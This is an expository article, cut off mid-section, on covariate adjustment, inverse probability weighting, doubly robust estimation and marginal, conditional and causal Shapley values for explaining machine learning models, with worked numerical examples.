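# Covariate adjustment and data reweighting in causal explanation of machine learning models

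## Observing a feature versus setting it: adjustment, weighting and their assumptions

Covariate adjustment and data reweighting are statistical methods for estimating what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value, using data in which nobody set it. They come from epidemiology, demography and survey statistics, and have more recently been used to explain machine learning models. Such a model takes in the features of a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an output, usually a prediction of some outcome. People who rely on the model want to know which features matter and how much. The easiest way to answer is to compare the average output, or the average real outcome, of cases that have a feature with that of cases that lack it.

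Features often occur together, so a feature can be associated with an outcome it doesn't affect. In an example from Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), people who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smokers carry lighters. Taking the lighters away would not prevent any cancers. The gap in cancer rates is an *observational difference*, which compares cases that happen to have different values of a feature. An *interventional effect* is the change in the average outcome that would follow if someone set the feature, and for lighters it is zero. Adjustment and reweighting try to recover the interventional effect from data that directly show only the observational difference. Whether they succeed depends on the *estimand*, the exact quantity the analyst wants, and on assumptions that the analyst can only partly check against the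 data.

### The model's output and the outcome in the world

An explanation can concern the model's output or the outcome that the model predicts, and a feature can affect one without affecting the other. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the two by distinguishing each true feature of an object from the corresponding input to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but anyone with access to the model can change the input without changing the object, and then only the output changes. The causal relations inside this technical system are trivial because the inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer.

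*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model trained to predict drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure in the input raises the number of drownings the model predicts, but selling more ice cream does not cause more people to drown.

A feature can also affect the outcome but have little influence on a model's predictions. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses simulated datasets to show both this mismatch and its reverse. In one dataset, hidden variables drive the outcome and the recorded features are noisy copies of them. A good predictor uses every copy, but changing a copy would not change the outcome. In another, each variable in a chain affects the next, and only the last affects the outcome directly. A predictor that has the whole chain needs only the last variable,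 so the earlier ones have no influence on its output, although changing them in the world would change the outcome. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for predicting intervention effects from a table of data, includes a similar case, in which a feature has a large causal effect but a low score under TreeSHAP, a common importance measure for tree-based models.

Cheng and colleagues worked out conditions under which the two targets agree. They flip one binary input, keep the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that this average differs from zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that there are no unobserved variables, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly, and the independences in the data match those in the causal structure. These conditions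 are demanding, and even where they hold, the result covers only direct causes, so features that affect the outcome only through other features still score zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, warns that most such methods compute associational quantities, and that the assumptions that would make them causal are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied. This seems right for claims about the world, and for claims about how the prediction would change if a feature changed in the world, since other features may then respond and alter the prediction too. It is too strong for the narrower question of how the output changes when only one input value is edited.

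### Setting a variable

Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a feature from setting it. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among the cases where X equals x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average Y would have if someone set X to x in every case.

Observing a feature and setting it can give very different results, even in a model small enough to check by hand. One such model has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and its output is f = x1 + 3·x2. The inputs usually agree. Both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in another 40%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%.

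Among the cases with x1 = 1, 80% also have x2 = 1, so the average output is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. Among the cases with x1 = 0, only 20% have x2 = 1, so the average is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The observational difference for x1 is therefore 2.8. If we instead set x1 by hand and leave x2 alone, x2 equals 1 in half of all cases, so the average output is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 with x1 set to 1 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 with x1 set to 0. The interventional effect is 1, the coefficient of x1 in the formula. The other 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 of the observational difference comes from x2, which is more often 1 where x1 = 1.

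### Which variables to adjust for

Adjusting for a variable means comparing cases within each of its levels and then averaging over the levels. Some variables must be adjusted for and others must not be, depending on their causal position.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the feature and the outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) includes a well-known medical example that compares two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), and a less invasive procedure in 289 of 350 (83%). But doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. Surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). The raw comparison misleads because stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and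 the result.

A *mediator* is a variable through which the feature has part of its effect. Adjusting for it removes that part from the estimate. In a simplified example from *Causal Inference*, aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease only by reducing blood platelet clumping. Among people with the same degree of clumping, aspirin therefore appears to do nothing.

Mediators are another reason to state the estimand explicitly. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospital policy sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, a mediator that protected them. Under that policy, the lower risk may even be a real effect of having asthma. With intensive care held fixed, asthma may well be dangerous, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would need to estimate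 that effect instead.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates an association between them. Suppose a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease and are otherwise unrelated. Among people with heart disease, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must account for their illness. An analyst who looks only at heart patients would wrongly conclude that the variant prevents smoking. Adjusting for every available variable is therefore a bad rule, even when it is limited to variables that precede the feature. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) describes one such variable, which shares one unobserved cause with the feature and another with the outcome. Adjusting for it opens a path between feature and outcome that was previously closed.

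Pearl's *back-door criterion* gives a test for these cases, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A back-door path is any route between feature and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature, whatever the direction of the other arrows. An *adjustment set* Z, the covariates to hold fixed or reweight, passes the test if it contains no direct or indirect effect of the feature and blocks every back-door path. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects.

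A variable can be both a confounder and a collider. In a diagram by Zhao and Hastie, X4 is a common cause of the feature X1 and the outcome Y, and also a collider on the path X1 ← X3 → X4 ← X5 → Y. Without adjustment for X4, the effect of X1 on Y is confounded. Adjusting for X4 alone removes that source of confounding but opens the path through X3 and X5, so the adjustment set also has to include X3 or X5.

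When Z passes, the interventional average follows from quantities that anyone can observe:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

This is the *adjustment formula*. It differs from the ordinary conditional average only in its weights, which are the shares of the covariate levels in the whole population, P(Z = z), rather than their shares among cases with X = x. In the kidney data, 51% of all patients had small stones. Weighting each treatment's success rates for small and large stones by 51% and 49% gives about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure, which are almost exactly the raw rates with the two procedures swapped.

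The data are not enough to determine which causal diagram is right. Suppose the formula from the two-input example, x1 + 3·x2, now determines a real outcome. If a background factor causes both x1 and x2, adjusting for x2 blocks the back-door path, and the effect of x1 on the outcome is 1. If x1 instead causes x2, then x2 is a mediator, so setting x1 also changes x2, and the total effect of x1 on the outcome is 2.8. Both diagrams produce the same table of frequencies. Under either diagram, increasing only the x1 input of a model with this formula by 1 adds 1 to its output.

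### What has to be true

The formula gives a causal effect only under three assumptions, which *Causal Inference* calls "often heroic" for non-experimental data.

*Consistency* means that a case that already has X = x shows the outcome it would have had if someone had set X to x. This fails when "setting X" is vague. A man can gain 20 kilograms by exercising less or by eating more, and these may affect his heart differently, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" may have no single value. Many properties that people want to use to explain models, such as the politeness of a text, are vague in the same way.

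*No unmeasured confounding* (also called conditional exchangeability) means that, among cases with the same covariate values, those with different values of the feature would have had the same average outcome had they received the same feature value. Suppose a study of heart transplants records the severity of each patient's condition but not whether they smoke, and doctors prefer to operate on non-smokers. Among patients of equal severity, those who received a transplant are then still less likely to smoke than those who did not. No test on the recorded data can rule out such confounding, because the data don't include the outcomes patients would have had under the other treatment. An analyst can at best bound the resulting error, known as omitted variable bias.

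*Overlap*, or positivity, means that every covariate level in the population occurs with every value of the feature. If doctors give a transplant to every patient in critical condition, the data contain no information on how such patients fare without one. Overlap is the only one of the three assumptions that can be checked against data, at least when there are few covariates.

Randomisation makes adjustment for confounders unnecessary. If chance alone decides a feature's value, the feature has no common cause with any other variable, so the observational and interventional averages are equal. Raskutti and colleagues prove the corresponding result for importance scores, which is that under randomisation, consistency and positivity, a feature is statistically independent of the outcome if and only if intervening on it does not affect the outcome.

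When the outcome is a model's own output and the adjustment set contains all the other inputs, overlap is the only assumption that can fail. The other two hold by construction. A case with x1 = 1 has the output that the model returns for x1 = 1, and there can be no unmeasured confounder because the output depends only on the inputs.

### Regression, weights and their combination

The adjustment formula does not specify a method of computation. Imbens's survey *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes using the back-door criterion to select the covariates, then adjusting for them by matching, weighting, regression or doubly robust methods.

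*Outcome regression* follows the formula literally. It fits a model g(x, z) of the average outcome given the feature and the covariates, sets the feature to x in every case, and averages the fitted values. In the two-input example, the correct regression is g = x1 + 3·x2, and averaging it over all cases gives a difference of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.

*Inverse probability weighting* (IPW) weights each case by one over its *propensity score*, the probability that the case has the feature value it has, given its covariates. A case whose feature value is rare for its covariates gets a large weight, so that it also represents similar cases with more common values. IPW does not require a model of the outcome.

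| x1 | x2 | Share of cases | Output | Propensity score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

In a sample of 100, the 40 cases with both inputs at 1 count as 50 after weighting, and so do the 10 cases with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The weighted average is then (50 × 4 + 50 × 1) / 100 = 2.5 for x1 = 1 and (50 × 3 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 1.5 for x1 = 0, so the difference is again 1. In the weighted sample, x2 = 1 is equally common at both values of x1, so x1 no longer predicts x2.

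Weighting and adjustment agree because the propensity, P(X = x | Z = z), cancels. Among cases with X = x, each covariate level z occurs in proportion to P(X = x | Z = z) · P(Z = z), and weighting multiplies its contribution by 1 / P(X = x | Z = z), leaving the adjustment formula in expectation. The two methods therefore always agree when they use the true regression and the true propensities. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both, and the methods give different answers because the estimation errors differ.

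A *doubly robust estimator* combines them. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, use a version that goes back to work of the 1990s. For a feature X with values 0 and 1, and with e(Z) for the probability that X = 1 given Z, the estimated effect is the average over all cases of

g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + X·(Y − g(1, Z)) / e(Z) − (1 − X)·(Y − g(0, Z)) / (1 − e(Z))

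The opening difference is the outcome regression estimate. The remaining terms correct that estimate using the regression's errors on the observed cases, weighted by inverse propensity. If the regression is right, its errors average to zero whatever the weights, so the correction vanishes. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors measure how far off the regression is.

We can test this on the two-input example if we replace the correct regression with a bad one that ignores x2 and returns the raw group means, 3.4 for x1 = 1 and 0.6 for x1 = 0. The initial estimate is then their difference, 2.8, which includes all the confounding. For x1 = 1, the regression's errors are 4 − 3.4 = 0.6 when x2 = 1 and 1 − 3.4 = −2.4 when x2 = 0. After weighting, each value of x2 makes up half the cases, so the correction is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 2.4 = −0.9, and 3.4 becomes 2.5. For x1 = 0, the errors are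 2.4 when x2 = 1 and −0.6 when x2 = 0, so the correction is +0.9, and 0.6 becomes 1.5. The corrected estimate is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.

Double robustness protects the estimate only if either the regression or the propensities are correct. If the bad regression is kept and the propensity is wrongly assumed to be 0.5 for every case, the corrections come to zero on both sides and the formula returns 2.8. Double robustness also does not correct for a covariate missing from both parts. Chernozhukov and colleagues fit both parts with machine learning on separate folds of the data (cross-fitting) and use a formula that is insensitive to small errors in either (orthogonality).

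### What large weights cost

Weighting has a price in precision. When a few cases carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on those few, however large the dataset. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the 50 cases with x1 = 1 in the table, the weights sum to 100 and their squares to 312.5, so the effective sample size is 32, or 64% of the group. Suppose the inputs agreed more often, in 99% of cases, with P(1,1) = P(0,0) = 0.495. Out of 1,000 cases, about 495 would have both inputs at 1 and a weight of 1.01 each, while about five would have x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 and a weight of 100 each. Those five would make up half the total weight, and the effective sample size would be just under 20 out of 500, or about 4%.

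A low effective sample size warns that thin overlap has reduced precision, but a high one doesn't rule out a complete lack of overlap, which the analyst has to check for separately. If the two inputs agreed in every case, the estimated propensities and the weights would all be 1, and the effective sample size would be 100%. The weighted difference would then be 4, the joint effect of both inputs, and nothing in the weights would reveal the problem. Overlap can easily be absent by chance. When the inputs agree 99% of the time, a sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

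Common remedies limit the weights. In an example on retirement savings, Chernozhukov and colleagues trim propensity scores at 0.01 and 0.99, which still allows weights as large as those in the 99% example. Bottou and colleagues set any weight above a cap to zero, then use the known range of the outcome to bound what the discarded cases could have contributed. With a cap of 2 on the original table, the cases with weight 5 drop out, and we can conclude only that the average output with x1 set to 1 lies between 2 and 4. This interval contains the true value, 2.5, and its width shows how much the answer depended on the rare cases.

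Reweighting can work well when the propensities are known and the data cover the range in question. Bottou and colleagues used it on the system that places ads in the Bing search engine. An ad needs a minimum score to appear in the prominent position above the search results, and the engineers multiplied that minimum by a random factor on each page. By reweighting data from 22 million pages, they estimated how clicks and revenue would have changed under other settings. The estimates closely matched the results from separate traffic in which the minimum was lowered by about 18%. The uncertainty grew sharply outside the range that the random factor covered. The team knew the propensities exactly because it had chosen the random distribution. People who explain a model from existing data seldom have this advantage.

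### When querying the model is enough

None of this estimation is necessary if the feature is a direct input, the question concerns the model's output, and the analyst can run the model. The model is then the outcome regression, with no fitting error. Setting x1 to 1 in all 100 cases, running f and averaging the outputs gives 2.5, and doing the same with x1 set to 0 gives 1.5. Bottou and colleagues call this replaying the data. It works whenever one knows every function on the causal paths from the point of intervention to the point of measurement. Reweighting is useful when some function on those paths is unknown, such as how patients respond to a treatment or users to an advertisement.

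Estimation is most clearly necessary when the question is about a real outcome. The model then at best approximates the average outcome given its inputs, and whether those inputs form a valid adjustment set depends on causal relations in the world. Estimation is also necessary when the feature is an *attribute*, a property that people can name but that is not an input. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, so the analyst has no entry for wing colour to overwrite and has to compare images that differ in wing colour and in much else.

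Queries that fall outside the data are more problematic. If x1 and x2 had always agreed in training, then x1 + 3·x2, 4·x1 and 4·x2 would all have fitted equally well, and the effect of changing x1 alone would be 1, 4 or 0 depending on which formula training produced. Querying the model will correctly show which formula it learned, but it uses inputs that never occur, so the answer may be of little use to someone who cares how the model behaves on realistic cases. Weighting uses only real combinations of inputs, but it reduces the effective sample size and cannot help where a combination is absent.

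### Partial dependence, permutation importance and Shapley values

Many explanations of models use one of three standard summaries, and each involves a choice about what happens to the other features.

*Partial dependence* is the average output when the analyst sets one feature to a given value in every case and leaves the other features as they are. In the example it is 2.5 at x1 = 1 and 1.5 at x1 = 0. Zhao and Hastie observe that this definition has the same form as the adjustment formula, with all the other features as the adjustment set. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Raskutti and colleagues give the case of an output equal to the product of two independent inputs, where the second averages zero. The partial dependence on the first is then zero everywhere.

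*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy falls when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases, breaking the feature's link with the outcome and the other features. If the true outcome equals f, shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.5, and shuffling x2 raises it to 4.5. The second increase is nine times the first, although the coefficients differ by a factor of three, because the metric squares errors. The score is in units of lost accuracy and does not show the direction of an effect, so it is not an effect estimate.

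The *Shapley value* divides a single prediction among the features. It needs a function V(S) that gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The share of feature j is its contribution V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S), averaged over all orders in which the p features could be added one at a time:

φ_j = Σ_S [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)] / (p · C(p − 1, |S|))

Here S runs over the sets of features that leave out j, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(p − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. When both inputs are 1, the output is 4, which is 2 above the overall average. If V averages each unknown input over its values in the whole population, x1 receives 0.5 of that difference and x2 receives 1.5. V can instead average over only the cases that share the known values, which gives different shares because the inputs are correlated.

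## A model with one irrelevant input: how Shapley values fill in missing features

Every Shapley value depends on how the analyst fills in the unknown inputs. *Marginal* Shapley values average them over the whole population, while *conditional* Shapley values average them over only the cases that share the known values. In the two-input example, f = x1 + 3·x2 with both inputs at 1, the marginal shares are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, and the conditional shares are 0.8 and 1.2. Learning that x1 = 1 makes x2 = 1 more likely, so the conditional version gives x1 some credit for x2's effect. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation, and the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

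Researchers disagree about which version is right. The dispute is easiest to follow for a model that ignores one of its inputs.

### An input that the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues take the model f(x1, x2) = x1, where x1 and x2 are always equal. Half of all cases have both inputs at 1, and the other half have both at 0. The model never uses x2, so one would expect x2 to get no share of any prediction. The expected output V for each set of known inputs is:

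| Known inputs | V, conditional | V, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | x2 (equal to x1) | 1/2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The versions differ only when x2 alone is known. Someone who learns x2 can infer x1, and therefore the output, so the conditional expectation is x2. The marginal expectation does not use the link between the inputs, so it stays at 1/2.

With two inputs, the Shapley value of x2 is the average of its contributions when it is added first and when it is added second. In the conditional version these are x1 − 1/2 and x1 − x1 = 0, so the value is x1/2 − 1/4, which is +0.25 when both inputs are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0. The value of x1 is the same. In the marginal version x2 contributes nothing in either position, so the value of x1 is the full difference between the output and its average, x1 − 1/2.

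Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. One of their defining properties is that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. The conditional result seems to contradict this property, since x2 gets credit even though f does not depend on it. Janzing and colleagues explain that the property applies to V, not f. Under conditional expectations, V changes when x2 becomes known, so x2 counts as a contributor.

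### Changing the input but not the object

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one for explaining an algorithm's output. Their argument builds on their distinction between an object's true features and the algorithm's inputs. Overwriting one input leaves the object unchanged, so the other inputs are still copies of its other features. They keep the joint distribution they had before, including any correlations among themselves. The average output after the intervention is therefore the average of f with the chosen inputs S fixed and the rest drawn from the whole population:

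E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. In the example, setting x2 to 1 in every case doesn't change x1, which is still 1 in half of them, so the average output stays at 1/2. If we instead keep only the cases where x2 is already 1, x1 is also 1 in all of them, and the average output rises to 1.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular framework, in 2017. They defined it with conditional expectations but, because these are hard to compute, approximated them with marginal expectations by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity from the start, and that later attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations better were a mistake. The marginal version has since become dominant. Whitehouse, Sawarni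 and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that Lundberg and Lee came to advocate it for its causal interpretation, and that the most common software packages use it.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, where they took a feature's correct share to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. They simulated Gaussian data with three features, one of which had a coefficient of zero, and then with ten features, three of which had coefficients of zero. They also used a public dataset of smartphone sensor readings with 10,299 cases and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained the prediction for a random case. They report that marginal values came closer to the correct shares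 and, in the simulations, were most precise for the features with zero coefficients.

For a linear model, the benchmark in these experiments is the exact marginal Shapley value. The experiments show how far conditional values differ from marginal ones when features are correlated, but they cannot settle the dispute, because someone who rejects the marginal definition has no reason to accept the benchmark.

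### Why some researchers prefer conditional values

Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland argued in 2019 that marginal Shapley values can give wrong explanations when features are highly correlated. In that case, marginal averaging combines values that rarely or never occur together. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model whose inputs include a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Marginal averaging can evaluate this model on licensed drivers who are too young to have a licence.

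The irrelevant-input example has the same problem. When x2 is known to be 1, the marginal expectation averages f(1, 1) and f(0, 1), but the combination (0, 1) never occurs in the data. This is harmless if we already know that f = x1. But training on such data could equally well have produced f = x2, which has different marginal Shapley values. The two models have the same conditional Shapley values, because conditional expectations use only the model's outputs on inputs that occur.

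Whether this is an advantage or a drawback of conditional values depends on the purpose of the explanation. Suppose x2 records an applicant's sex, and a bank has to show that its model does not use it. The bank needs to distinguish f = x1 from f = x2, which conditional values cannot do. An analyst who only wants to know which features carry information about the output can ignore the difference, because the two models give the same output in every real case. Rozenfeld reports that Hugh Chen and colleagues propose something similar, with marginal values for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional values for those that are "true to the data".

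Conditional values are also harder to compute, since they require estimating how the unknown features are distributed given every possible set of known ones. Rozenfeld regards the problem with marginal values as practical, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly. That seems fair when the model's behaviour on odd inputs is of interest, but it doesn't help a user who needs to understand how the model treats realistic cases.

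### When one feature affects another

Marginal values also leave out any effect that a feature has through another feature. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) includes these effects. Like Janzing and colleagues, Heskes and colleagues compute V by intervening, but they intervene on the features of the object itself, before they become inputs to the model, so other features that depend on the changed one also change.

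We can return to f = x1 + 3·x2, with the same frequencies as before, and suppose that x1 causes x2. When both inputs are 1, there are again 2 units to divide.

| Version | V, x1 known | V, x2 known | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Causal | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Setting x1 to 1 in the world makes x2 equal 1 in 80% of cases, so the causal V is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, as in the conditional version. Setting x2 to 1 does not affect its cause, x1, so the causal V is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, as in the marginal version.

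The three versions measure different things about the model's output. Marginal values measure how the output changes when someone edits the inputs without changing the object they describe. Conditional values measure how an observer's expectation of the output changes as the observer learns the features. Causal values measure how the output changes when someone changes the features in the world and then runs the model on the resulting inputs. Heskes and colleagues also split each causal value into a direct and an indirect part. Here, x1 has a causal value of 0.95, of which 0.5 is direct and 0.45 comes from its effect on x2.

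Their main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. Causal values, computed on the assumption that season affects weather, divide the credit between season and temperature, so the explanations for the two days differ.

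The drawback is that causal Shapley values depend on a causal diagram. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires at least a partial causal order of the features and, for features that share a place in that order, a judgement about whether a common cause or mutual influence links them. In the irrelevant-input example, the causal Shapley value of x2 is x1/2 − 1/4 if x2 causes x1, because changing x2 in the world then changes the input that the model uses. It is zero if x1 causes x2, or if a common cause determines both. All three diagrams produce the same data, but the conditional value matches the causal one only if x2 causes x1.

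Christopher Frye and colleagues use causal order differently, in *asymmetric* Shapley values that average over only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the small example, x1 always comes first, so it receives 1.4 and x2 receives 0.6. The shares can depend on the assumed order even when neither input affects the other. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent, evenly split inputs is 1. When the output is 1, averaging over both orders gives each input 1/4. Assuming that x1 comes first changes the shares to 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.

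Rozenfeld uses asymmetric values to argue against conditioning. If x2 caused x1 in the small example, the asymmetric shares would be 0.2 for x1 and 1.8 for x2. Averaging these with 1.4 and 0.6 gives the conditional values, 0.8 and 1.2. Rozenfeld shows that this holds for any model with two features and concludes that conditional values are "fundamentally flawed" because they treat a correlation as if each feature caused the other. That conclusion follows if conditional values are supposed to measure effects, but they need no causal direction if they are supposed to measure only what each feature reveals about the output.

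### Features that look relevant because of a collider

Conditioning causes a further problem when the question is which features matter for a real outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, the glucose reading is 85 plus 0.4 times the patient's carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and eating one breakfast does not affect whether a patient has the disease.

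The glucose reading is a collider, because both breakfast and diabetes raise it. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, since breakfast accounts for more of the glucose. With Martin and Haufe's numbers, a patient with a reading of 135 has a 98% probability of diabetes if their carbohydrate intake is 40, but only 7% if it is 80. Conditional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrate intake a negative relevance, which a reader could easily take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

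Martin and Haufe's alternative, *causal context* or cc-Shapley values, sets the other features instead of conditioning on them. For an outcome Y, a feature X_j and a set S of other features, they compute

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and average over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose reading cuts its links to breakfast and diabetes, so no association between the two arises, and carbohydrate intake gets a value of exactly zero. Martin and Haufe prove that the same holds for any feature that has no open path to the outcome in the causal diagram. Glucose remains relevant. Information about breakfast now adds to the relevance of glucose, because it makes the reading easier to interpret.

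The formula conditions on the observed value of X_j instead of setting it by intervention, because diabetes raises glucose, but forcing a patient's glucose to some value would not change whether the patient has diabetes. *Do-Shapley values*, which are computed by intervening on every feature, are therefore zero for both glucose and breakfast. Because cc-Shapley values are computed by conditioning on X_j, they are not interventional effects. They measure an association after removing the distortion from colliders, and they generally do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

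Martin and Haufe argue that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues have the same fault as conditional ones. Those values explain the output of a fitted model, and every input is a cause of that output, even an input that is an effect of the real outcome. A good diabetes model uses breakfast to correct the glucose reading, so with the reading set to 135, a higher carbohydrate intake lowers the predicted risk. When Martin and Haufe computed causal Shapley values for the example, high intake again had a negative value. This accurately describes how the model responds, but it would be an error to take it as a finding about diabetes.

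To see how often colliders matter, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They compared one feature's regression coefficient on its own with its coefficient when they also observed or set a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient substantially, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. In another simulation, of diabetes and body mass index (BMI), conditional Shapley values assigned negative relevance to a high BMI, while cc-Shapley values assigned it positive relevance, as medical knowledge would suggest. On real protein measurements, cc-Shapley values stayed closer to each protein's individual association with the target, but the correct values for these data are unknown.

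Scoring each feature on its own would also avoid collider bias, but Martin and Haufe reject this because it misses interactions. For example, in the model that returns 1 when exactly one input is 1, neither input alone predicts the output. Their own method requires a complete causal diagram with no hidden common causes. It also fits two models for every pairing of a feature with a set of other features, and the number of such sets doubles with each added feature.

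### Confidence intervals for average Shapley values

Analysts often summarise a feature's importance by averaging its absolute or squared SHAP values over all cases. Whitehouse and colleagues give a method for calculating confidence intervals for these averages. They use marginal Shapley values, but apply them to the true regression of the real outcome, E[Y | X = x], which the analyst must estimate from data.

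The obvious method, fitting a model and averaging its SHAP values, carries the model's errors directly into the average. A standard confidence interval is valid only if those errors shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, and this is generally impossible even when the regression has a simple known form. The interval may therefore be centred on the wrong value even in a large sample.

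Whitehouse and colleagues remove most of this bias in much the same way as a doubly robust estimator does. They add one correction for errors in the estimated SHAP values and another for errors in the regression. The regression correction multiplies each case's prediction error by a weight built from ratios of the form

ω_S(x) = p(x_S) · p(x_rest) / p(x)

This ratio is how common a combination of features would be if the known and unknown features were independent, divided by how common it actually is. For the two-input example, it is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 when the inputs agree and 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 when they differ. These are half the inverse probability weights of 1.25 and 5, so the correction reweights the data to remove the correlation between the inputs. After both corrections, the remaining bias depends on products of estimation errors, so each estimate can converge more slowly than 1/√n.

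The average absolute SHAP value needs an extra step, because the corrections rely on a smooth function and the absolute value has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with |φ| · tanh(β|φ|), where φ is the SHAP value, and let β grow with the sample size so that the approximation becomes exact in the limit. The usual interval also fails for a feature that is irrelevant in every case, because the variance in its formula is then zero. They suggest setting a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

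Whitehouse and colleagues' simulations test the estimated SHAP values of individual cases but not the confidence intervals, so they don't show how often the intervals contain the true average in samples of realistic size. With five correlated inputs and 20,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.141 for a corrected method that used all the data at both stages of fitting, and 0.288 for an uncorrected method that split the data between the stages. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the correction from that of using more data, although Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved accuracy.

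The theory also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of features that marginal averaging creates must be possible in the real data. The irrelevant-input example violates this condition because x1 and x2 are always equal. The combination (1, 0) therefore has probability zero, so the ratio divides by zero and the average outcome there is undefined. One can still compute marginal Shapley values for any model fitted to these data, but the true regression has none for a confidence interval to cover.

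## Permuted features: querying a model where it has no data

Permutation importance and partial dependence also depend on overlap because, like marginal Shapley values, they can combine values that never occur together. Suppose the inputs of f = x1 + 3·x2 agree in 99% of cases. The mixed combinations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), then make up 1% of the data, but shuffling x1 raises their share to half. Shuffling affects a case's error only if it changes that case's x1, and 99% of those changes turn a common combination into a mixed one. The importance of x1 therefore depends almost entirely on the model's outputs for combinations that were nearly absent from the training data.

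A fitted model still returns an output for a mixed combination, but that output mostly reflects how the learning algorithm extrapolates, meaning how it predicts far from any training data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; revised with Siyu Zhou in 2021), Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Earlier studies had found that permutation importance overstates the importance of correlated features, and Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation.

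### How extrapolation inflates importance

To know the right answer in advance, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features:

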